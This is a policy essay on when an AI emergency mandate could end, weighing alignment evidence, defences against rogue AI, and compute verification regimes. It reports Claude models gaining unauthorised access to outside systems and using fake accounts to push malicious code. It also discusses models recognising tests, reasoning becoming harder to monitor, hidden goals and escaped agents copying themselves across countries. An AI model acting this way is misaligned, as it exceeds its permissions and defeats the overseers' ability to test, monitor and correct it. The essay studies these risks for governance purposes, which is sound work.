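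A record without incidents is only as reliable as the search for them. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In August it found a fourth, dating from January, in transcripts the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an automatic filter flagged 9.2 million of these, Claude reviewed them, and the company found nothing else as severe. This search was thorough, but Anthropic ran it only after a serious incident and a lucky discovery, and a model from the same family as those under investigation did much of the reading.

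The incidents also led Anthropic to raise its own risk rating. In June, Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk of Mythos 5 "very low". By September it rated the risk "low rather than very low", citing the recent disclosures. The change is small, and the company deserves credit for making it. But a government that had ended an emergency mandate because of the June rating would have relied on a judgement that lasted less than three months.

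Even a perfect record would cover only the powers an AI has held so far. A system with hidden aims would have good reason to behave well until it had more power, so years of reliable office work might reveal little about how it would behave in charge of an army. (Whether a quiet period shows safety or only successful control is a wider problem, which applies to every kind of end condition.)

### Looking inside the model

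If researchers could explain why a model behaves well, they would not need to infer its alignment from its behaviour. Finke describes a research programme to list a model's "features", the distinct concepts that make up its computation. To meet his condition, the list would have to be complete, and people would have to understand every feature on it. Most interpretability researchers work along these lines, he writes, but they have not agreed on a version that could serve as a condition.

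Anthropic's measurement of test awareness shows that current tools can detect a particular state inside a frontier model and connect it to a particular decision. That would be very useful to a certifier, but it is still far from an exhaustive list of the states a model might have. An investigator who looks for suspicion, deceit and ambition may find all three and miss something nobody has named. Scher and colleagues describe the deeper workings of these systems as effectively opaque to human observers.

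Reading the reasoning a model writes as it works is an easier way for developers to see what it is doing, but this reasoning is becoming less informative. AISI found that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out the steps, and Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have reported similar declines in their own recent models, according to 凤凰网科技. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that takes long reasoning or is hard to hide, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

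### Arguments and proofs

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes close to a safety case. Its section on misalignment makes eight claims, among them that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe if such misalignment exists. Critics can challenge each claim separately, and Anthropic itself lists weaknesses, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their capabilities may change suddenly with scale.

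Anyone deciding whether to end a mandate would need to know how much risk such phrases permit. Suppose "very unlikely" means a 2% chance that a model is misaligned throughout, and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the safeguards work. The chance that the model is misaligned and the safeguards fail would then be 0.8%. These are not Anthropic's numbers, and even if both happened, today's models may not be able to cause an irreversible catastrophe. For an AGI, 0.8% would be a high risk to accept, particularly if developers released several new models a year.

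Part of the argument also depends on what the models cannot do. This is a sensible basis for judging a present-day system, but it weakens as models become more capable, so a safety case for superintelligence would have to rest almost entirely on the system's aims.

Outside readers can check such reasoning only up to a point. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many of these documents, tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 is low. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the company's marginal risk ratings "a function of vibes", since it gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions. Relying on it would still be uncomfortable for a decision that can't be reversed.

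Mathematical proof would leave less room for judgement. Finke's example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. Researchers would first use interpretability tools to extract the algorithms a neural network has learned. They would then write the safety requirements formally and have a computer check a proof that the extracted algorithms meet them. Such a proof might rule out harmful output or cap its probability. Finke would also want the method to work for systems useful enough to provide a significant share of the economic benefits of unrestricted AI, because a proof about a very simple system would not justify lifting restrictions.

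Finke notes that many developers treat this programme as intractable. Since they formed that opinion, producing the proofs has become much less of an obstacle. In pre-release testing, Mythos 5.2 took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Proofs are no longer the main constraint, but researchers still have to extract an algorithm that is faithful to the network, and someone has to write down what the AI must never do.

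The second task may be the harder one. One can prove that a program never writes outside a given block of memory, but to prove that an AI never helps anyone to seize power, somebody must first define power, help and seizure in terms of the system's inputs and outputs. Plan A demands a provable alignment plan, so it would face this difficulty at its most dangerous step.

### The next model

Even if certifiers got convincing evidence that one system was aligned, it would not automatically cover the next one, and new systems arrive quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic described Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model it had released. Mythos 5 followed in June, and both Anthropic and AISI found it the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 were out by late September,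 and Mythos 5.2 by early November. The rate in the sandbox test fell by a factor of twelve between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. This is an improvement, but a property that changes this much in five months could also get worse.

The problem begins before release. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed the research abilities of Mythos 5.2 on an early snapshot, and its observations date from nearly seven weeks before the launch (METR, 2026). Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August risk report also covers an internal model, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, that the company does not intend to release. A certificate limited to public products would not cover that model.

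One reply is to certify the alignment method rather than the model. Two of MIRI's four conditions do this, one covering the research field's record and the other the consensus about its methods. A certifier could test a method by having developers predict, before they train a model, how it will misbehave and how often. If the predictions held over several generations of models, they would give good reason to trust the method for the next modest increase in capability, but less reason to trust it for a large one. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only at advanced levels of capability, where humanity could not recover from a failure.

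Plan A offers another answer, which is to let trusted AIs align their successors. This could work well if each generation is better at the job than the last. But if errors build up, even small ones matter. If each new generation had an independent 99% chance of keeping the alignment of the one before, alignment would have about a 90% chance of surviving ten generations and about a 60% chance of surviving fifty. An intelligence explosion could produce fifty generations quickly.

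Proof that one project's AI is safe doesn't make a rival's AI safe, and lifting the restrictions would let the rival build it. A safety method that every developer could use would help, but only if they all used it and somebody checked that they did.

### Experts who do not agree

The experts MIRI and Finke would rely on may never agree. In the 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people at everything, while most put it lower. Finke suggests surveying American and Chinese experts on the main risks and the most promising remedies, but expects that a survey now would find many contradictions and no clear majority.

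Better data will not always settle whether a model is aligned. AISI and Anthropic both studied how Claude models behaved around the July incident and found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about the reason, which could be better training or greater awareness of being tested. The reason matters for an end condition because an improvement due to training is evidence of alignment, while one due to awareness means the test has become less informative.

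Numerical thresholds are of limited help. Anthropic watches for a sustained doubling in the pace of its research that it can attribute to AI. METR, as quoted by Mowshowitz, estimates the company's speed-up at about 1.9 times, and potentially as much as 3 times. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz objects to that decision but accepts the company's decision on misalignment.

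The consensus condition is a sensible precaution at the beginning, because it would be rash to declare the emergency over while well-informed people still think catastrophe is likely. Over decades, however, the condition would give a lot of power to the most pessimistic members of the profession, some of whom might never accept any evidence. A mandate should require them to state in advance what evidence would change their minds, and give less weight to anyone who cannot.

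It would also help to ask narrower questions. Experts who disagree about the chance of extinction can often agree on whether a given model passed a given test. Finke encourages AI companies to develop their existing rules for when a model can be released into conditions that would be sufficient for relaxing an international agreement. Whoever signs the certificate could then check a list of findings instead of forecasting the future of civilisation. Which findings are sufficient would still be a political decision, and governments would have to make it when they write the mandate.

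Agreement among experts can also mislead. If they all rely on the same company's tests, their agreement is little better evidence than the company's own opinion. METR drafted its summary of Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic could then review and edit it before METR approved the final text. METR discloses this. The arrangement may be harmless for a product launch, but a certificate that ends a global emergency would need evaluators with their own access to the model.

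### Aligned with whom?

Under AISI's definition, an aligned AI acts as intended, but the definition does not specify whose intentions count. If an AI faithfully serves the head of the project, the world is safe from an AI takeover, but that person could still use the AI to seize power. Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers who could refuse or desert. A leader with enough obedient AI systems would need far fewer of them.

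Scher and colleagues would probably reply that misalignment is much the greater danger. They accept that AI used for surveillance, propaganda and repression could lead to an extreme concentration of power, but think that humanity can probably survive this, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would permanently disempower it. That is a reason to deal with misalignment first, but it does not show that solving misalignment would end the acute risk period, because a regime that used superintelligence to protect itself might also be impossible to remove.

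A more promising response is to align the AI with something other than its owners' wishes, such as a published set of rules that also binds the owners. The AI that controls the missiles in Plan A has some of this independence. Testers would then have to check how an AI responds to unlawful orders from its leaders, and inspectors would have to look for secret loyalties trained into it. Such an AI would also be harder to correct if its judgement proved bad, since it might treat the people trying to correct it as usurpers. Whether and when a model should refuse its makers is a constitutional question that a project's technical staff should not decide.

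A certificate should at least identify whose instructions the AI follows, which orders it refuses and who can change those rules. Without these details, a finding of "verified alignment" could be correct even if the AI would help a would-be autocrat take power.

### What alignment evidence could trigger

Alignment evidence could reasonably end one stage of a mandate, provided that the change can be reversed. For example, a certifier could allow more organisations to use a model, or raise the ceiling on training compute by one step, if the model had done well in tests and under attack, had worked for a year under close monitoring, and had a safety case that outside critics failed to break. If the next model turned out worse, the certifier could lower the ceiling again, as long as inspectors still knew where the chips were.

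The same evidence would not justify publishing the model's weights, which nobody can take back once they are public, or allowing superintelligence. Such decisions require an explanation of the system's aims that also holds for its successors, and no current method provides one. They also require a solution to the problem of rival developers, which alignment research cannot supply.

Each certificate should cover a named version of a model and lapse when the developer substantially changes the model or a serious incident comes to light. It should also require the project to begin sharing control of the model with other institutions, because a project's leaders have the most to gain from keeping an AI to themselves just after they learn that it will do what they ask.

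## Could defences against rogue AI mark the end?

Even a sound alignment certificate covers only the systems someone has examined, and a rival can always build another that no one has examined. Defensive stability is a different end condition that does not require every AI to be safe. It would hold once defences throughout society could contain a dangerous AI released anywhere, without one body controlling all development. Containment can reasonably be taken to mean that people would find and stop the system while the damage was still local and repairable, even if they could not prevent all harm.

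If the condition held, one developer's mistake would no longer threaten everyone, and ordinary governments could regulate AI much as they regulate other hazardous industries. The same defences would help against people who misuse AI. A project can work on alignment in its own laboratory, but building these defences across society takes work from water companies, hospitals, volunteer programmers and DNA suppliers, most of whom take no orders from whoever holds the mandate.

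### How the balance shifts as both sides invest

The balance of offence and defence is the relative ease of carrying out attacks and of stopping them. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that which side AI favours can depend on how much both sides invest. In the paper's simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, extra investment by both sides first helps the attacker and later helps the defender.

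The cyber model concerns zero days, software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a system contains N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, both at random. The defender misses a fraction (N − D)/N of the flaws, so the attacker can expect to hold A × (N − D)/N zero days. With ten flaws, that comes to 0.9 when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five, 0.9 when each finds nine, and none when each finds all ten. As both sides put in more effort, the number rises at first because they mostly find different flaws, then falls because the defender has found nearly everything the attacker could use.

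The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent. If both use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. It also assumes that no new flaws appear, whereas real defenders have to work faster than programmers introduce them. In 2026, a more important simplification is that the model treats a flaw as closed once the defender finds it. Somebody still has to write a repair and install it on running machines, so D should be the number of flaws repaired.

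Even in theory, defence wins in the end only if the defender can cover every point of attack and full coverage nearly always works. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence can meet these requirements. If a ship fires one interceptor at each missile and each interceptor works 90% of the time, on average one missile gets through in an attack of ten, and ten get through in an attack of a hundred, even though the ship fires ten times as many interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, so their argument gives little guidance on defending against them.

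### The case that defence may never suffice

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of half of global output for more than a decade. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

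On his account, a vulnerability closes when people can, at a reasonable cost, stop the technology from doing unacceptable damage. This is close to defensive stability, but adds a condition on cost. If no protective technology is possible, the vulnerability is permanent unless the world loses the ability to make the dangerous technology. General protection would then require far stronger global governance and preventive policing, perhaps including real-time surveillance of everybody. In such a world, a mandate that waited for adequate defences would never end, or would turn into a mandate for that policing.

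In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. His warning applies to an emergency mandate because its holder could cite the hypothesis as a reason to stay in power for ever.

MIRI's case against relying on defence is more specific to AI. Scher and colleagues call defensive technology a noble aim but expect AI to enable some attacks that are cheap and infeasible to stop, possibly including biological weapons. Even where defence would eventually win, attacks may come before the defences are ready. Superintelligence could also open up new classes of technology, such as advanced nanotechnology or new methods of psychological manipulation. Scher and colleagues consider it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and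 too hard to defend against. Needing only one such technology makes their argument much stronger. If there were ten potentially catastrophic technologies, and each independently had a 95% chance of being defensible, the chance that all ten were defensible would be only about 60%.

People who favour defensive technology can reply that the order of inventions is partly a choice. Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that protection arrives first or soon after. And if defenders can eventually find and repair nearly all the flaws in their systems, the danger in the meantime is a reason to hurry, which is how Anthropic justifies its work on cyber security. These replies deal well with attackers who have a temporary lead, but less well with weapons that nobody can ever stop.

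For those weapons, the better reply is that defenders can intervene earlier. A disease with no cure does less harm if nobody can obtain the materials to make it. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored providers could sell synthetic DNA as a service, instead of anyone being able to buy a synthesis machine. That defence would not need a monopoly on AI. However, it works only against dangers that somebody has thought to look for, so MIRI's argument remains strong for technologies that only a superintelligence could invent. Good defences could justify handing back control over AI of a known level of ability, but not letting developers build superintelligence.

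### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory builds the first AI that can break into the control systems of power grids without human help. Seven months later, models with the same ability are widely available, because rivals have caught up or someone has stolen the original. If grid operators need twelve months to harden their systems, society is exposed for five months, but if they need only six, the defences are ready a month early. The condition is met when hardening reliably takes less time than the ability takes to spread.

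"Reliably" sets a high standard here because attackers can choose their targets. If most operators finish in six months but one in ten takes eighteen, the slow ones are exposed for eleven months, which a reassuring average would not show.

The seven months may also overestimate the time defenders have, because an AI that escapes from the laboratory that built it does not have to wait for rivals to catch up. Defenders would then have only the time between the laboratory's discovery of the new ability and the escape, and they could use it only if the laboratory told them about the ability. A strict version of the condition would therefore require defenders to finish hardening before the laboratory runs the model anywhere it could escape from.

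The mandate also slows the spread of dangerous abilities by restricting chips and keeping methods secret. If these abilities take seven months to spread under the mandate but would take three without it, a society that needs six months to harden passes the test before the handover but no longer passes once the mandate ends. The certifier therefore has to estimate how fast the abilities would spread after the handover, which nobody can observe in advance.

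### What to measure

People could measure the main parts of hardening time, though it is not a single number. The table lists a suggested measure for each of three areas and a check on all three, along with a similar-looking figure that would mislead.

| Area | What to measure | What would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber security | Share of serious flaws that operators have repaired on running systems within a set time of discovery | Average time for the repairs people have finished |
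| Biology | Share of DNA suppliers and synthesis machines with effective screening, tested with disguised orders | Share of all orders that suppliers screen |
| Autonomous agents | Time from an agent's first unauthorised action until someone stops its last copy | Time until someone notices the first copy |
| All three | Share of surprise exercises in which defenders contain the threat | Results of exercises that defenders knew about |

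A patch protects users only once they install it, and some cannot do so quickly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note in *Superintelligence Strategy* that critical infrastructure can go unpatched for years or even decades. Some systems must run without interruption, some depend on old software for compatibility, and some use products whose makers have gone out of business. Browsers such as Chrome, which receive frequent updates, are much easier to protect. A national average would combine these different cases, so patching needs to be measured separately for each sector.

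In biology, screening most orders can still give almost no protection. If suppliers screen 95% of orders, a competent attacker will order from a supplier that doesn't screen. Screening is also only the first layer of defence. Once a pathogen is spreading, the speed of the response matters most. An outbreak that doubles every four days turns one infection into more than 30,000 in sixty days, and stopping it twenty days sooner would cut that number by a factor of 32. Hendrycks and colleagues expect cures for engineered pathogens to lag behind the threats. Before a society ends an emergency mandate because of its screening, it should know how long it would take to detect an outbreak and isolate the people infected.

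Autonomous agents may take a long time to detect. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January intrusion described in the previous section, even though it already held the records and the model was not trying to spread. Stopping an agent that copied itself between countries would also require someone in each country with the authority to switch off machines, and some knowledge of where the chips are.

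Surprise exercises would show whether these defences work together. Testers could place disguised DNA orders, release a harmless program that behaves like an escaped agent, or let the strongest available model attack a copy of a water company's network. They would need many trials. Even after 60 successes in a row, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that defenders fail less than about 5% of the time. A 5% failure rate would be good for ordinary crime but too high when a single failure could be catastrophic.

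### What Project Glasswing has achieved

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, instead of releasing it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the programme of the same name as a head start for defenders of critical software. Launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The programme is the closest thing so far to a trial of the worked example, but Anthropic had doubts about the timing from the beginning. In a launch statement quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push*, the company wrote that defending the world's cyber infrastructure might take years, while AI was likely to advance substantially within months.

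Software flaws have proved easier to find than to fix. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reported that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws within weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier AI model two versions before. Repairs to open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, went far more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Anthropic also reported that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, though that average may exclude the hundreds still unpatched.

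In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers already had much of the same ability and the head start was shorter than it appeared. But finding flaws is only part of an attack. Anthropic's update cites AISI's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated multistep cyberattacks.

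The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October. Yet when Anthropic (2026) announced a new programme for infrastructure and open-source software that month, it acknowledged that it had not "achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

VulnCheck, a security company, gives the most critical count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). On 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings in open-source software, with only 217 marked as fixed. In about two months, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

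Those figures probably make the repair rate look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that outsiders can see only the repairs to open-source software, not those that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly make to their own products. Findings marked as duplicates also rose from 2 to about 1,670 in the same two months, and VulnCheck suggests that other people are finding and fixing those flaws first. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, such overlap helps defenders once they have repaired the flaws. Until then, it is a warning that attackers may be finding them too. Some findings may not be real problems. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 reports from a related Anthropic scanning service.

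VulnCheck found evidence of real attacks on only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The low count could also mean that attackers did not yet have comparable tools, or that the repairs came in time. In any case, a large amount of known repair work was still unfinished after seven months. On this evidence, open-source software does not meet the condition.

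### Proofs and attacks in the autumn

Another approach is to prove that certain flaws cannot exist. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it found. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) compares this with the seL4 operating system kernel, which took 20 person-years to verify. In the cyber model above, a proof reduces N, the number of flaws to find, so it helps even if attackers get better tools. But the guarantees are narrow. One shows that single-threaded test programs built from a particular library cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. The 123 libraries are also few compared with the more than 1,000 open-source projects Anthropic had scanned by May.

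Meanwhile, on 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers used cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all it had seen.

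This finding suggests that defences can work but that too few organisations have them. The remedies are mostly familiar, such as installing updates promptly and requiring more than a password to log in. Organisations that have not taken these steps after decades of advice will not automatically do so once better defensive AI is available. The finding also concerns attacks by people with today's tools, so it does not show that the same precautions would stop a more capable AI acting on its own.

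### Why deterrence is no substitute

Threats could deter governments, which have data centres, cities and alliances to lose, but they may not replace hardening against rogue actors. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the great powers already restrain one another through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that bid for AI dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by covert cyberattack or, in the extreme, by striking its data centres. They limit this claim to states. They argue that deterrence constrains the intentions of superpowers, but that rogue actors are less predictable and the world has to limit what they are able to do.

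An escaped AI is harder still to deter. It has no territory or population to threaten, and its copies might be running in several countries, including the one making the threat. Threatening to delete it might work if it wants to survive, but the threat is credible only if people can find and delete every copy, in which case they already have the containment that the condition requires. Deterrence between states can still make escapes rarer by giving governments a reason to guard their own projects and watch each other's, but it doesn't stop an individual from deliberately releasing a system.

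### Measuring again with each new model

Passing the test once would not be enough to mark the end, because defences that contain this year's models may fail against next year's. In the worked example, if a significantly more capable model appears every six months and each one opens a five-month gap, society is exposed for five months out of every six. If a new one appears every four months, the gaps overlap and the exposure never ends. Defenders then have to harden systems faster than developers improve their models, or someone has to slow the developers down.

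Better models also help defenders, but only if defenders get them in time. Under Glasswing, one company, Anthropic, chose to give them early access. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the wider arrangement that followed in October, with three levels of access for vetted security teams and safeguards that block most cyber work on its public models. Anthropic restricts this work because the skills used to find and repair a flaw can also be used to exploit it. After a handover there might be many frontier developers, and any of them could skip early access for defenders to save time.

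A handover based on defensive stability should therefore leave some permanent duties in place. Every developer would have to give defenders access to any significantly more capable model before releasing it, and testers would repeat the exercises with that model as the attacker. If they found a gap, the release would wait until the slowest critical sector had closed it. Ordinary regulators could enforce this rule, much as they ground unsafe aircraft, if the law gave them the power before the emergency agency gave up its own.

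## Could a working global verification regime mark the end?

Defences would matter less if nobody could build a dangerous AI in secret. Much of the case for a monopoly on frontier training is that a government that gave up its lead could not tell whether its rivals were keeping to the same limits. A verification regime would let states check on each other through inspections, chip accounting and monitoring. Each country could then license its own developers under common limits, and if a project broke those limits, the other countries would notice early enough to stop it.

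A verification regime works only if other states can detect a forbidden training run and respond before it finishes. The time the violator needs to finish is the "breakout time". Scher and colleagues accept that MIRI's draft agreement may leave too little breakout time, because countries would keep their chips. If countries scrapped the chips and the supply chain behind them, a rogue state might need a decade or more to rebuild.

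### What inspectors would check

Most proposals concentrate on hardware, because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. MIRI's draft sets its limits in floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that chips perform:

- Below 10^22 operations, developers may train a model without telling anyone.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, they need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
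- Above 10^24, nobody may train a model. For further training of models that predate the agreement, the limit is 10^23.

The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much computation as the limit allows.

Governments would first have to locate the chips that already exist. Under MIRI's draft, they would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, move it into a declared facility, and register its location and the type and quantity of its chips. They would update the register at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. At a realistic but optimistic efficiency, 16 H100s would perform 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in two years.

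Tracking new chips is easier because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Inspectors would also need access to China's emerging domestic supply chain.

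Inspectors then have to determine what the chips are doing, mainly whether they are training a new model or running an existing one (inference). With 2025 algorithms, chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions, so slow cables between groups of chips would hinder training much more than inference. Sensors can also record how much power the chips draw.

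A more exact method is to rerun some of the work. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how a data centre's operator could keep the inputs to each calculation while the verifier holds a short digital fingerprint of each output. Thousands of times a day, the verifier picks an output and the operator has to reproduce it in a secure audit environment inside the data centre. A small sample can be enough because the verifier can choose it at random. If auditors rerun one output in a thousand, an operator who falsifies 3,000 outputs has about a 5% chance of escaping detection. Where no method gives enough assurance, MIRI's draft would require the chips to be powered off and inspectors to confirm that they stay off.

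Challenge inspections cover suspected secret sites. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and both countries would keep their own intelligence efforts. Even so, a year without challenge inspections would be weak evidence of compliance.

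Informants could reveal what inspectors miss. MIRI's draft would forbid retaliation against them, void contracts that require their silence, and offer them and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues included these terms partly because nuclear safeguards have no equivalent protection.

### The chips nobody has found

In Plan A, the United States and China each move their chips to licensed data centres called "whitesites", which the other may audit. The AI Futures Project expects the two governments to track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. By the project's estimate, quoted in the discussion below its post *Additional research for Plan A*, a competent Chinese effort that started hiding chips a year before the deal could hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

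This share is small, but the total is so large that the median estimate in the same discussion is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for detection. At the efficiency MIRI assumes for 16 chips, that many would perform 10^24 operations in about eleven minutes. Hidden chips scattered over many sites would be much less efficient, but even at a thousandth of that efficiency they would need only about eight days.

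How dangerous missing chips are depends partly on whether the open projects continue. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, Kokotajlo argues that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. Under a halt like the one in MIRI's draft, the open projects would stop, so a covert project that made any progress would gain on them. A number of missing chips that would be tolerable under Plan A could therefore be unacceptable under MIRI's draft.

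Public information reveals much less than 98.5%. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI had identified the sites of 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and the owners of about 78%. Governments should do far better, because Epoch looked only for large facilities and governments could demand sales records and question staff. Satellite images would help them check what companies declare. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, found inconsistencies between commercial announcements and activity on the ground in two case studies of data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis.

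Satellites reliably find data centres only above about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site just below that size could complete a run of 10^24 operations in a little over a day. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detecting hidden chips is the first part of verification to become intractable as dangerous AI needs less computation. They also find that the eight proposals they compared put more emphasis on policing declared sites than on detecting hidden chips.

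### Failing without anyone cheating

A verification regime could work perfectly when it is certified and still fail a few years later, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation that a given capability requires. Scher and colleagues cite a historical rate of threefold a year. At that rate, a capability that once needed 10^24 operations would need only 10^22 after about 4.2 years. If the requirement fell sixfold a year, this would take about 2.6 years. Developers who don't have to report anything could then reach capabilities that MIRI's draft had prohibited.

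The same arithmetic applies to the size of the site that inspectors must find. Suppose a dangerous training run takes 10,000 H100-equivalents when the regime is certified, and the length of the run stays the same.

| Years after certification | Chips needed if the requirement falls threefold a year | Chips needed if it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3,333 | 1,667 |
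| 2 | 1,111 | 278 |
| 3 | 370 | 46 |
| 4 | 123 | 8 |
| 5 | 41 | 1 |

The run would fit on 16 chips, and so fall outside MIRI's register, after about 5.9 years at the slower rate and 3.6 years at the faster one. MIRI's technical body could lower the 16-chip limit, but Scher and colleagues already expect it to be hard to enforce. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

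Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computation by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of progress at once. A single discovery like this could remove much of a verification regime's margin, even if that margin had appeared to be several years.

MIRI's remedy is to restrict the research itself. The top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to interview, but tens of millions of people may have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points. Plan A would heavily limit algorithmic progress and let computing power grow instead, because algorithms, unlike chips, spread to covert projects.

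If the handover restores developers' freedom to do research, algorithms will improve faster and the verification regime that justified the handover will stop working sooner. Some research limits would therefore have to outlast the mandate. The certificate would also need an expiry date, based on how fast the computation requirement is actually falling.

Limits on training do not restrict the use of a dangerous model that already exists. The project might well have built AGI by the time a mandate ended, and anyone who stole a copy could run it without training anything. Scher and colleagues accept that controls would then have to cover inference too, which they expect to be much harder to verify.

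### What nuclear inspectors conclude

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, watch the facilities and compare the results with the accounts. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) treats the search for secret facilities as a separate task. Iraq showed the need for a separate search before 1991, when it ran a covert weapons programme while inspectors were checking its declared material.

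The IAEA's annual findings reflect this difference. For a state with an ordinary comprehensive agreement, the agency can conclude that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The "broader conclusion" is that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. To reach it, the agency must find no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities. The state must also have accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Japan and Canada, both open countries with large civilian programmes, each waited between four and five years for the broader conclusion after their protocols took effect. Other states have waited much longer, and the agency must renew the conclusion every year.

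An AI regime could not wait that long, because the computation needed for a given capability would fall 243-fold during a five-year investigation at the slower rate above. Inspectors who started out trying to rule out secret sites of 10,000 chips would need to rule out sites of about 41 chips by the end. They would do better to issue a limited finding quickly, such as "no undeclared cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents", and renew it often.

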